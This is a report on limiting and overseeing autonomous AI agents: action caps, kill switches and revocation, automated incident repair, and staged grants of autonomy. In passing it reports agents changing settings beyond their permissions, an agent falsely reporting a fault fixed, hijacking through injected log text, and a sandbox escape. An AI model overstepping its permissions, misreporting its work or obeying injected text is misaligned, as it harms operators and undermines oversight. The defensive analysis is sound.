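The same thing happens with per-task budgets. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, note that someone who splits a goal into n tasks, each with a budget of B, can use a total of nB. If the shop allows 20 deletions per task and its agent runs 30 tasks a day, the real daily limit is 600. Wei and Xiong propose adding a rolling budget for the person or organisation behind all the tasks.

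Sub-agents need to draw on their parent agent's budget. In *Concordat* (2026), a parent that delegates work gives up part of its own budget, so the two cannot spend the same amount twice. An early version of the software accepted negative amounts, which let a parent increase its budget by delegating.

Two agents can still overspend by acting at the same time. If the shop allows one more purchase and both agents check the counter before either buys, both will buy. Wei and Xiong prevent this by combining the check and a reservation into a single step that nothing can interrupt. If the seller never confirms the purchase, the reservation remains in place until someone determines whether the purchase went through.

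Some limits also take effect late. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that checks totals between actions. It can stop an agent after 20 calls, but it can't stop a single call from running too long or costing more than expected.

### What happens at the limit

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends slowing an agent down as it nears a daily budget and cutting off a session that is out of control. That suits spending on model use, but slowing down deletions only spreads the damage over a longer time, so the agent should stop and ask before continuing.

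A shared cap also gives a hijacked agent a new way to disrupt the shop, by using up the budget and blocking everyone else's work. When the budget runs out, Parkinson and colleagues would send further requests to the owner instead of refusing them, and investigate the cause. Smaller budgets for each workflow also help. When one workflow misbehaved in Mohammadi's simulation, these budgets raised the share of work another workflow could complete from 48% to 89%, and the overall limit still held.

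The shop also has to decide what happens when the counter fails. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* warns that its limits let requests through by default if the limiting service is unavailable, and that customers should not rely on them alone for security. Letting requests through is reasonable for a search tool, but a counter for deletions should block them when it can't read the total.

### The most harm before someone intervenes

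Caps make it possible to calculate a worst case. Suppose an agent can take at most r actions a second, people need T seconds to detect a problem and stop the agent, and one action can do at most h of harm. Before it stops, the agent can take no more than r × T actions. If a cap allows only C actions in that time, it can take no more than C either. Both limits apply, so

harm ≤ h × the smaller of C and (r × T)

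If an agent can delete 50 databases a second and stopping it takes 60 seconds, it can delete 50 × 60 = 3,000 databases. A cap of 20 deletions in any ten minutes reduces that to 20. If each database costs $40 to rebuild, the cap reduces the worst-case cost from $120,000 to $800.

Without the cap, halving the response time would still allow 1,500 deletions. To match the cap, people would have to detect and stop the agent within 0.4 seconds. For an agent that makes one deletion a minute, a five-minute response limits the loss to five deletions, so the cap adds no protection.

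The cap protects less if it renews while nobody is watching. AISI took three days to notice its agents' behaviour on the live internet, and in that time a cap of 20 deletions every ten minutes would allow 8,640. An agent that reaches the cap should therefore stay blocked until a person unblocks it. The cap should also apply to any ten-minute period. If the count resets at fixed times, an agent can make 20 deletions just before a reset and 20 just after.

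T has to include the time the stop takes to work. An administrator can block a caller at AWS's gateway by setting its permitted rate to zero, but the change may take 30 seconds to apply. A caller making 50 deletions a second could make another 1,500 in that time. Mohammadi simulated a circuit breaker that halted all the agents once losses reached a limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker received loss data instantly, and at 2.2 times the limit when the data was 50 time steps old.

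The figure for h must be the worst case, not the average. Deleting two of three copies of a file does almost no harm, but deleting the third loses the file.

### When one call can do all the damage

If a single action can destroy the business, even a cap of one unreviewed action is too high. PocketOS lost its database in one call, so limiting the agent to 20 deletions, or to two, would not have prevented the loss.

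Mohammadi's budget partly addresses this by deducting the loss each action is likely to leave after recovery, so one very harmful action can exceed the whole budget. But someone has to estimate that loss, and when the simulation used estimates that were half the correct amount, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs without any warning. Overestimates only blocked useful work, so estimates should be set higher when the loss is uncertain.

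A more dependable approach is to make the worst action less harmful. The four common ways to do this each cover a different kind of loss.

**Delayed deletion** hides an object immediately and destroys it later. Like the 48-hour window that Railway extended to its API, the delay has to be long enough for people to notice the loss, apply to every way of deleting the object, and be outside the agent's control. The shop also needs a separate process for personal data it has promised to erase quickly.

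**Protected backups** sit in an account that none of the agent's credentials can reach. A backup service with its own identity can copy data out of production, but nothing in production can change or delete the copies. If the shop takes 600 orders an hour and backs up hourly, it can still lose up to 600 orders. The shop also needs to keep old copies for longer than a fault might go unnoticed, because backups made after the fault corrupts data will contain the corrupted data. Staff should practise restoring a backup, since an untested one may not work.

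**Versioned storage** keeps a file's earlier contents when a person or agent overwrites or deletes it. The agent's role should allow it to write new versions but not to erase old ones, switch versioning off or shorten how long old versions are kept. Versioning works well for documents and configuration files but less well for databases, where restoring one table can leave it inconsistent with the others.

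**Gradual release** gives new code to a small share of customers first. Suppose a shop takes 300 orders in the 30 minutes it needs to notice a faulty checkout and restore the old version. If the fault loses every order, releasing to everyone would lose all 300, while releasing to 1% of customers would lose about three. The release job should control the share and increase it only if errors stay low.

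Releasing a change to few customers is a poor way to find rare faults. If 1% of customers get the new checkout, it handles about 144 orders a day. If it fails on one order in 1,000, the chance of seeing a failure that day is about 13%. Gradual release also gives little protection when a change affects a database that all customers share, or when code steals card numbers without causing errors.

None of these measures can take back a sent email or a leaked secret. Holding outgoing messages for ten minutes gives staff a chance to cancel them, but once a message is sent, the only protection is having required approval or withheld the data beforehand. Wei and Xiong likewise require fresh human approval for irreversible disclosures, payments and physical actions.

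### Stopping an agent

Cancelling an agent's run often doesn't stop all of its actions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all six, at least one kind of tool could complete its action after the framework reported the run as cancelled. This happened, for example, when a tool ran in a separate thread that the framework could not interrupt.

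Pausing for approval had a similar flaw. In all five of the frameworks that can pause before an action, another action from the same step could go ahead while the person was deciding. Live models triggered this in 215 of 1,200 runs, on tasks Khan had written to make it possible. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, but an attacker's text could still make them act in parallel.

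Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how an agent's work can outlive the agent. An operator cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the process exit. Meanwhile, another company's queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a worker there completes the action. A safe stop therefore has to reach the places where actions take effect:

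1. Block the agent at every enforcement point and at the services it uses.
2. Revoke its credentials, its sub-agents' credentials and any credentials they created.
3. Halt its queued jobs, scheduled jobs and automatic retries.
4. End its processes, keeping the logs.
5. Find every change that was under way and establish what happened to it.

A revocation may take time to reach every service. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) considers eight gateways that each store a copy of an agent's permissions. A gateway can receive the revocation and still act on its old copy. In *Mandato* (2026), an enforcement point refuses actions if its revocation data is older than a set limit. This prevents the problem but also blocks legitimate work when updates fail.

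An operator who stops an agent should not also shut down everything it touched, because a shared worker may still be serving another team. Zhu and Wang let such a worker continue under that team's permission but refuse anything that depends on the stopped agent's permission.

Unfinished changes need the most judgement. Suppose the shop stops its agent after 6,000 of 10,000 orders have been copied into a new table. If the checkout still uses the old table, staff can delete the new one. If the checkout has already switched, the new table may hold the only record of recent orders, so staff should finish the copy instead. They need their own credentials for this, because the agent's credentials no longer work.

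When nobody knows whether an action went through, repeating it could charge a customer twice. LangGraph can cause this by rerunning a step from the beginning when someone resumes a paused run. Staff should first check the outcome with the receiving service. If they have to repeat the request, they should send the same unique key as the original, so that a service that checks such keys ignores the duplicate.

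### Testing that the stop works

The shop can test its stop mechanism in staging with a harmless job. The agent and a sub-agent each write a numbered record every second. The agent also starts one slow call and queues another job for five minutes later. A tester then stops the agent without warning and watches the records at the receiving services, not the agent's own log.

The stop passes if all of these hold:

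- No new record appears after the time the shop has allowed for stopping.
- The slow call has no later effect, and the queued job never runs.
- Every service refuses a copy of the agent's credential used from another machine.
- Restarting the agent's process does not let it continue.
- An unrelated agent keeps working normally.

The last condition matters because a general outage would also stop the records. The tester should keep watching until the longest retry delay and credential lifetime have passed. Surapani and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which a user grants an agent database access for an hour and revokes it after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 must fail, even if the agent has stored its credential, and the earlier queries must have succeeded.

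Zhu and Wang ran a small set of such tests with simulated services. In three runs, they only cancelled the task or withdrew its authority centrally, and an action the agent had already scheduled still went ahead. In two other runs, they also placed a block at the receiving service, which then rejected the action. The service also rejected it in two more runs, which tested a restarted process and an outdated one. If the evidence is incomplete, Zhu and Wang record the result as indeterminate, never as a successful stop.

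The test also measures part of T. If the last record appears 45 seconds after the tester gives the command, an uncapped agent deleting 50 databases a second could delete 2,250 more after someone tries to stop it.

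## Automatic repair of running systems

Stopping an agent in the middle of routine work usually does little harm, but stopping one that is repairing an outage, or making it wait for approval, keeps the service down for longer. However, a wrong repair can spread the outage to services that were still working. How much freedom to give a self-healing system therefore depends on how often its repairs are wrong and how much damage a wrong one does.

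### When automation without a language model failed

On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure, which involved no language model, to the software that manages DynamoDB's DNS records, the entries that translate a service's name into network addresses.

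One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan of which load balancers (machines that distribute traffic) should receive requests. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, so that updates continue if one copy fails. The failure involved two of them, here called A and B:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, which was true, and then ran into unusually long delays.
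2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and Enactor B applied one of them.
3. Enactor A, still relying on its earlier check, replaced B's plan with its own old one.
4. Enactor B's clean-up routine deleted very old plans, including the one A had just applied. DynamoDB's regional name now had no addresses.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so the automation couldn't repair the damage. Engineers restored the records by hand about two and a half hours after the failure began. They first had to get some internal tools working again, because the outage had broken those too.

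Each program followed its own rules. The flaw was the gap between checking the plan's age and writing the plan. If the check and the write had been a single step, the system would have rejected the old plan.

Later that morning, a second automatic repair removed working machines from service. AWS's network load balancers test the machines behind them and stop using any that fail. They were testing new machines before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines alternately failed and passed. Automatic failover then left some applications with too little capacity. Engineers fixed this by switching it off.

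AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw. It is also adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks. Any self-healing system needs a similar limit, and an off switch that works even when the service under repair is down.

### What an agent adds

Fixed rules can repair only faults that someone foresaw. An agent can diagnose a fault that has no rule by reading logs, comparing measurements and consulting past incidents. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) therefore recommends fixed rules for known failures and agents for incidents whose diagnosis depends on context.

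Two experiments support keeping the rules. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model acting without checks restored service in 64% of trials, compared with 66% for a runbook, a fixed list of responses to known faults. In a different test, reported in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) found success rates of 72% for an unchecked model and 76% for a runbook. The model also caused more harm in both tests. All the faults were of known types, which favours a runbook, so the results are weak evidence of how the two would compare on a new kind of fault.

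A correct diagnosis often doesn't lead to a correct repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) introduced R2Act, a test of 302 recorded incidents caused by faults injected into a demonstration online shop. Each incident has an answer key of valid and invalid repairs. The strongest models, which could look up relevant material before answering, named the faulty service in 91.4–99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8–60.3%. Even when these models correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5–62.0% of their repairs were invalid.

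In one incident, the shop's cart service couldn't look up another service's address. An agent could correctly identify DNS as the cause and still restart the cart service, which would come back with the same fault. The valid repair was to fix the DNS lookup.

Qi and colleagues also tried a lookup table that assigned one repair to each type of fault. When given the correct diagnosis, the table gave a valid repair 59.9% of the time, about as often as the best model did after a correct diagnosis. This suggests that the models' advantage was in finding the fault. It also suggests that choosing the repair requires details neither method used well, such as which route or memory setting to change.

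When the researchers ran one model's repairs on the live system, 146 of its 302 proposals were valid and effective. That count excludes proposals marked wrong against the answer key, so it can't show whether any of those would also have worked.

### Agents with limited permissions on live systems

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 tasks in three working applications: an online shop, a business-management system and a workplace chat service. Each agent had an hour and could read the system's logs and measurements. Depending on the task, it could also use a few specific repair tools, open a restricted command line on selected parts of the system, or edit and rebuild one service, but it never had general control of the system.

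A repair had to pass two tests. First, the service had to meet its speed and error targets for three minutes under fresh traffic. Second, the repair had to survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, leave protected data intact and stay within the task's permitted changes.

The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time, and about 38% of all 3,000 runs passed. More reasoning helped only a little. Among eight models with the same five effort settings, going from the lowest setting to the highest raised the pass rate from 39.2% to 43.8% and more than doubled the cost per run.

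Fu and colleagues classified 1,948 failures, some under more than one heading. In 448, the agent changed a setting it wasn't permitted to change, most often in a different part of the system from the fault. In 782, the repair was in place when the agent finished but didn't last through a restart or the next trigger.

Agents also had trouble stopping at the right time. In 1,638 runs, the agent made every change in the reference solution, but 672 of those runs still failed. In about half of these failures, the only problem was that the service hadn't recovered, sometimes because a backlog was still clearing when the agent finished. Most of the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent had kept adjusting settings after fixing them. Agents passed 69.6% of the time when they changed nothing after a full repair, compared with 53.0% when they kept making changes.

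An organisation can reduce this second kind of failure by withdrawing the agent's write access after each repair. Separate software should then monitor the service under normal traffic, and the agent should regain write access only if that software finds that the repair hasn't worked.

### Rehearsing a repair in a copy

GuardedAct, the system that Cai and colleagues tested, tries each repair in a simulated copy before allowing it in production. It works in four steps:

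1. It collects a diagnosis, a map of which services call which, and recent measurements.
2. A language model proposes a ranked list of repairs. It can choose from only five types: restarting a service, draining its traffic, shifting traffic elsewhere, limiting requests, or restoring an earlier configuration.
3. Stand-ins for the real services replay the last five minutes of measurements. The system applies each repair to the copy and simulates the next 60 seconds.
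4. It calculates a confidence score for each repair and either runs the repair or sends it to a person.

The third step produces a predicted blast radius, here a number instead of a set of systems. It covers every service within three calls of the one under repair:

B = the sum of (w × p)

For each service, w is its share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the fraction of the simulated minute in which it performs worse. A service counts as performing worse if its slowest 1% of requests take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

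The confidence score combines this with how easily a repair can be reversed:

confidence = 1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for that incident. The reversibility score r is 0.90 for restoring a configuration, 0.45 for limiting requests, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining and 0.10 for a restart. The system runs a repair on its own if its confidence is at least 0.6.

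Suppose a restart would degrade a service with a weight of 0.8 for a quarter of the minute and another with a weight of 0.4 for half of it. The restart's blast radius is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the worst proposal has a blast radius of 0.5, the restart's confidence is 1 − (0.4 / 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.28, so a person has to review it.

If the model adds a far worse proposal, with a blast radius of 2.0, the restart's confidence rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82 and it runs unattended, even though it is as risky as before. The formula also never gives a configuration rollback a confidence below 0.9, however much damage the simulation predicts. An organisation that adopts this design should divide by a fixed maximum blast radius that it sets itself, and send any repair above that maximum to a person.

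Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a demonstration social network with 30 pods. They injected five types of fault 100 times each.

| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Healthy services harmed | Average recovery time | Repairs sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acting without checks | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 seconds | 0% |
| Runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 seconds | 0% |
| Model limited to the five repair types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 seconds | 0% |
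| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 seconds | 35.0% |

Restricting the model to five repair types accounted for more than half of the reduction in harm. This control needs no simulation, so it is a good place for a team to start. The average recovery time of 61 seconds is too short to expect in real use, because GuardedAct sent 35% of repairs to a person and an engineer can take several minutes to respond.

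### Deciding whether to act at all

GuardedAct either runs a repair or asks a person. The method that Dai and colleagues published in July 2026 can also wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing. It chooses among these options to

maximise the expected sum of γ^t × reward, subject to: the expected sum of γ^t × false repairs ≤ ε

Here t numbers the decisions in an incident, and the discount factor γ gives later decisions less weight. The reward is 1 if an action resolves the incident, 0 if it partly resolves it or passes it to a person, and −κ if it is a false repair, meaning that it fails or makes things worse. The operator chooses ε, the budget for false repairs, which was 0.10 in the main test.

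The penalty κ for a failed repair determines how confident the system should be before attempting one. For a single decision with no partial outcomes, a repair with success probability p has an expected reward of p − κ(1 − p). Passing the incident to a person scores 0, so the repair is better only if p is greater than κ ÷ (1 + κ). With a penalty of 3, the repair needs more than a 75% chance of working.

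Two repairs can be equally likely to succeed but carry very different risks. Dai and colleagues compare restarting a database with clearing a cache, each with a 70% chance of success. On scales from 0 to 1, the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache has 0.10 and 0.98. Their method therefore checks three risks separately: blast radius, irreversibility, and uncertainty, which it measures by how much five prediction models disagree. It rejects a repair that exceeds the limit on any one of them.

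In one example, a network fault cuts off a payment service. The runbook would restart the service, which could corrupt payments in progress. The method rejects the restart because its estimated irreversibility is 0.59, above the limit of 0.55. It drains the service's connections instead, and the incident ends in 52 seconds. The margin was only 0.04, so a slightly lower estimate would have let the restart pass the irreversibility check.

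The researchers trained and tested the method on Train Ticket, a demonstration booking system with 41 services. They injected 11 types of fault and tried the possible repairs in isolated copies, which produced 8,320 records of decisions and their outcomes.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False repairs | Decisions passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acting without checks | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
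| Runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Risk-constrained method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The first column includes incidents that people resolved after the system passed them on. The method also exceeded its 10% budget for false repairs, with a rate of 11.2%. With a 5% budget, the rate was 7.8%. Changing the budget makes the system more or less cautious but does not cap the rate, so an operator who needs a firm limit has to enforce it separately.

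The system asks on-call staff less often when they are busy, and this feature deserves more suspicion. As their load rose from 0.5 to 0.8 on the test's scale, the share of decisions it passed to them fell from 27.8% to 2.8%. This saves attention during a string of small faults. But staff are also busy during a major outage, when the diagnosis is least certain and a wrong repair can do the most damage. A safer system would be more likely to wait or do nothing when nobody is free to answer, and would keep its limits on risky repairs unchanged.

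### Where rehearsal and rollback fail

A fault that depends on the size of the real system may not appear in a smaller copy. When DynamoDB returned, the software that manages AWS's physical servers had to reconnect to all of those in the region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries added more work until the software made no progress. Engineers, who had no procedure for this, limited incoming requests and restarted selected machines. A small copy would probably have recovered unaided. GuardedAct's copy differs from production even more, because its stand-ins replay measurements instead of running the services' actual code.

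Rolling back code doesn't undo what the code has already done. If a faulty release has charged customers twice, restoring the earlier release won't refund them. If it has saved orders in a new format, the earlier release may be unable to read them. GuardedAct gives every restart the same reversibility score, although restarting a program that stores nothing is far safer than restarting one with payments in progress.

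Both methods also depend on a correct diagnosis. Dai and colleagues replaced the true cause with a random one in 30% of incidents, and false repairs rose from 11.2% to 15.1%. Random errors are a fairly easy test, since a broken sensor can cause the same error every time. In GuardedAct, a repair that looks harmless but targets the wrong service can still run unattended.

Bad data can also make a failed repair look successful. Fu and colleagues changed one task so that an outside process reintroduced the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault because its test happened to run before the fault returned. A recovery check should therefore run for several minutes and use real traffic.

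Two repairs that are each reasonable can still cause harm together. Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, replaces machines whose credentials have expired. During the October outage, machines couldn't renew their credentials, so Redshift began to replace them, but AWS couldn't start new machines either. The affected groups of machines stopped answering queries while they waited for replacements, and AWS didn't restore the last of them until 4:05 the next morning.

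GuardedAct and the risk-constrained method assess one repair at a time, so neither would reliably catch collisions between repairs. A team can prevent some of these collisions by allowing only one repair at a time on services that depend on each other. A system that replaces machines should also start each new machine before it retires the old one.

### One incident and three possible repairs

Suppose the shop takes ten orders a minute. Twenty minutes after a release, 30% of checkouts start to fail because they can't get a database connection, so the shop loses three orders a minute. The engineer on call needs 15 minutes to respond and choose a repair, and the shop loses 45 orders in that time.

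The self-healing system should call the engineer immediately and can try a safe repair in the meantime.

Let q be the chance that a repair is wrong, and W the extra orders lost if it is. A correct repair saves the 45 orders, so acting before the engineer arrives is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × 45 > q × W

which means that q must be below 45 ÷ (45 + W).

The agent proposes three repairs while seven orders a minute are still succeeding. The first is to restart one of the checkout's six copies, which would be unavailable for 30 seconds. The second is to roll back the release, which could stop all orders for two minutes and lose 14 that would otherwise have succeeded. The third is to raise the database's connection limit, which uses more memory and could crash the database for an hour, losing 420 orders.

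| Repair | Extra orders lost if wrong | Worthwhile if wrong less than | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one copy of the checkout | About 1 | 98% of the time | Unattended, once |
| Roll back the release | 14 | 76% of the time | Unattended only if a person approved the rollback in advance |
| Raise the database's connection limit | 420 | 10% of the time | After approval |

The shop should measure q from its own repairs. Until it has enough records, it can reasonably assume the 39.5–62.0% that Qi and colleagues found. At those rates, only the first two repairs are worth trying. Databases may be even harder to repair automatically. Fu and colleagues cite a test in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of database faults and the best automated system only 17.9%.

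The restart is safe because the checkout keeps its orders in the database, so a restarted copy loses little. The system should save that copy's logs first, since a restart can destroy evidence. If the failures continue, the system shouldn't restart the other five copies, because the fault is probably elsewhere.

The rollback needs more care because the formula counts only lost orders, not orders that the old version might misread. The shop also requires a person's approval for production releases, including rollbacks. Once a test in staging has shown that the old version can read data written by the new one, the reviewer who approves a release can approve its rollback at the same time, perhaps for the next two hours. Without that approval, the system should have the rollback ready for the engineer.

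Sometimes none of the three is right. For example, if every failed order had gone through one payment company that was reporting an outage, the system should leave the checkout alone and tell the engineer why.

### Separating investigation from repair

Investigating a fault requires broad read access, while repairing it usually requires permission to change only one thing. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three agents. One plans but can't run commands, another can only read the system, and the third can make changes using a list of permitted commands. The system solved 66.3% of 86 operations tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 41.9% for the previous best. It also handled long logs and memory differently, so the separation may not explain the gain. The score also doesn't measure how much harm the separation prevented.

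AWS's product for this work, now called AWS Ops Agent, at first investigated problems but did not repair them. According to AWS's security documentation, the only changes the agent's tools could make before August 2026 were opening tickets and support cases. The agent can now carry out repairs, but a person has to approve every change.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the new feature on two faults in a demonstration network. For a missing network route, the agent investigated and proposed adding the route, but did so only after Takayama approved the change. The application then recovered. For a deleted firewall rule, the agent found the fault but couldn't restore the rule, because that operation wasn't on AWS's list of supported repairs.

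When someone approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials limited to that operation and the resources it affects. AWS's *ApprovalAction* ties each approval to one paused call. The agent refuses some operations even after approval, including deleting resources and loosening its own permission boundaries. Staff must delete resources themselves, with their own credentials.

The role behind these credentials is much broader. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) limits what the agent can be allowed to do, and it now covers almost everything except identity and account management. The first version, published in June, listed only ten operations. AWS's software narrows the role for each repair, so a flaw in that software could expose far more permissions. Customers can replace the standard role with a narrower one, and the shop should do so, allowing only the repairs it would be willing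 to approve.

AWS also describes a slower route for permanent fixes. The operations agent investigates, a coding agent writes the fix on a branch, a developer reviews the pull request, and the pipeline releases it. The shop should use this route even after an emergency repair has worked. If someone changes a setting directly in production and leaves the old value in the infrastructure code, the next release may restore the fault.

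Even with separation, an outsider may be able to mislead the investigation. The agent reads logs, and an outsider can sometimes put text into a log by sending the shop a strange request. That text could lead the agent to propose opening the firewall as a repair, so the approval request should show the exact rule that would change and the measurements behind the diagnosis.

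## Testing an agent before widening its autonomy, and withdrawing it when evidence lapses

Before an organisation lets an agent act without review, it needs some idea of how often the agent does something harmful. It can restrict the agent's permissions, cap its actions and test the mechanism for stopping it without learning that rate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "progressive deployment", in which an agent starts with little access and autonomy, and the organisation keeps evaluating it to decide when to expand or reduce both.

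Suppose the shop wants its coding agent to publish documentation corrections without human review. So far, the agent has edited documentation on its own branch, and a person has merged each change. The decision covers only this class of task. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) also sets autonomy by class of task, so a sales agent might assess potential customers alone but only draft contract terms.

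The shop first has to define a harmful correction, which here means one that gives readers a dangerous instruction, reveals private information or contains text that could redirect another agent. A harmful correction counts even if an enforcement point blocks it, because the shop is measuring what the agent attempts.

### Four stages

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to start | When the stage ends | Who decides |
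|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tests | Works in a disposable copy with fake credentials | A complete access inventory and a tested stop | Forward when every attempted bypass fails; back to design if one succeeds | Head of security |
| Proposals only | Drafts corrections for real requests but changes nothing | Passed isolated tests | Forward after 300 proposals, none harmful; back after a harmful one | Documentation lead |
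| Supervised action | Submits corrections for a person to approve | Passed the proposals stage, plus a tested undo | Forward after 300 corrections, none harmful on a second check; back after a harmful one | Documentation lead |
| Unattended action | Publishes corrections, while staff check a sample | All of the above, a daily cap and a signed assurance case | Back to supervision after a harmful correction, a failed control or a relevant change | Head of product |

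The last column follows advice from Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security vendor. As Zorz reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), he thinks the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome, while the security chief should be responsible for the limits and how quickly staff can stop the agent. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent can't promote itself. Promotion requires both evidence and a person's recorded authorisation, while demotion is automatic when quality falls.

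The six agencies recommend that the isolated tests include unusual cases and deliberate attacks, and vary the agent's tools, its autonomy and whether other agents are present. The shop should also repeat each test, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of attempts, one attempt has a 5% chance of catching it, and 20 attempts have about a 64% chance. The copy should hold no real credentials, because isolation can fail. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), it failed in an OpenAI evaluation that reached Hugging Face's systems.

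In the second stage, staff compare the agent's proposals with how people handled the same requests. Somebody has to judge each difference, since the person may have been wrong or both answers may be fine. If the shop plans to release only the proposals that a checker rates as safe, it should measure errors among those alone, as *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) does. For example, if ten of 1,000 proposals are harmful, the overall rate is 1%. But if the checker would release 400 of the 1,000, including eight of the harmful ones, the rate among released proposals would be 2%.

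The third stage tests the agent with real effects, but it relies on reviewers who may miss most of what goes wrong. The shop should plant a few harmful corrections to see whether reviewers reject them, and have a second person recheck every correction the reviewers approve.

Checking a sample in the last stage is more likely to reveal common problems than rare ones. If the agent makes ten harmful corrections in a month and staff check a random 10% of its work, there is a 65% chance that the sample includes at least one. If it makes only one, the chance is 10%.

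### What a clean record supports

Suppose each trial has the same chance p of a harmful action, and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the harmful rate | Harmful actions this permits in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,590 |
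| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

With 3,000 clean trials, the shop can claim that fewer than 0.1% of the agent's actions are harmful. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, that could still mean an average of up to ten harmful ones a month. An organisation that can tolerate one a month needs about 30,000 clean trials.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses this calculation to criticise the common rule of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. The 25.9% means that ten trials are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. It is not the chance that the next action fails.

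Taneja and Weber, who work for a vendor of permission gates, propose different thresholds for different actions. An agent would need 29 clean approvals in a row before editing documentation on its own (a failure-rate limit of 10%), 59 before running ordinary shell commands (5%) and 149 before changing business logic (2%). No number of approvals would allow it to deploy code, use credentials or run destructive commands on its own. They count every action a person rejects as a failure, and many of those actions would do no harm, but 2% is still a loose limit for code that handles payments.

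Their count returns to zero after each rejection, which gives a poor agent repeated chances to pass. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time would, by luck alone, reach 59 clean approvals in a row after an average of 392 approval decisions. The 95% confidence applies to one test of a fixed length, not to a test restarted until the agent passes. After a failure, the shop should find and fix the cause before starting a new count.

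Many actions are too rare for this method. If the shop makes 100 documentation corrections a month, 300 trials take three months and 3,000 take two and a half years. The shop will probably change the model long before then. For a rare and dangerous action, it has to rely on permissions and approval instead.

### Why real records prove less

An agent's actions are seldom independent, and Singh (2026) notes in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that correlated actions do not count as additional trials. Suppose an agent takes 3,000 clean actions in 30 sessions of 100. If one misunderstanding at the start of a session would spoil every later action in it, the test provides closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% of sessions.

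A record built under supervision has another weakness, which Taneja and Weber acknowledge in their own method. It measures how the agent and the reviewer perform together, but the next stage removes the reviewer. Suppose the shop counts only the harmful proposals that reviewers refuse, and its reviewers catch 13.6% of all harmful proposals, as the testers did in Anthropic's study. After 3,000 proposals without a refusal, the 0.1% bound applies only to harmful proposals that reviewers would catch. The rate of all harmful proposals could be as high as 0.1% ÷ 0.136, or about 0.74%.

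The trials may also miss the situation that causes trouble. If a situation occurs once in 10,000 actions, 3,000 trials have a 74% chance of missing it, but an agent taking 10,000 actions a month will encounter it about once a month. The shop should create such situations on purpose, for instance by giving the agent two contradictory pages or sending it a request during an outage.

Test results are even weaker evidence of how a system will behave when an attacker can choose its input. Singh shows that no finite test can rule out an attacker who stays inactive until the organisation approves the system, so the organisation has to keep monitoring the system and be able to revoke its approval.

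An organisation that applies the test to many classes of action should also expect some to pass by mistake. If 100 classes all had failure rates exactly at their limits, about five would pass. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that certificates of this kind hold only under assumptions that audits do not test. The shop should therefore write its assumptions beside the number.

### When to start again

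The shop has evidence about both the agent's behaviour and the controls around it. A new model makes the evidence about behaviour out of date, but the code host will still refuse a push to the wrong branch. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's authority can also become inappropriate without any change to the agent, for example when a security control fails. The table gives a reasonable response to each kind of change.

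| Change | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or instruction file | Repeat the behaviour tests in all stages |
| New tool or permission | Redo the inventory and the attack tests, then the behaviour tests |
| New environment or repository | Repeat everything |
| New memory, learned skill or sub-agent | Repeat the behaviour tests with the addition in place |
| Failed control | Stop unattended action, repair the control and attack it again |
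| Unreliable service that the agent depends on | Return to supervision until the service recovers |
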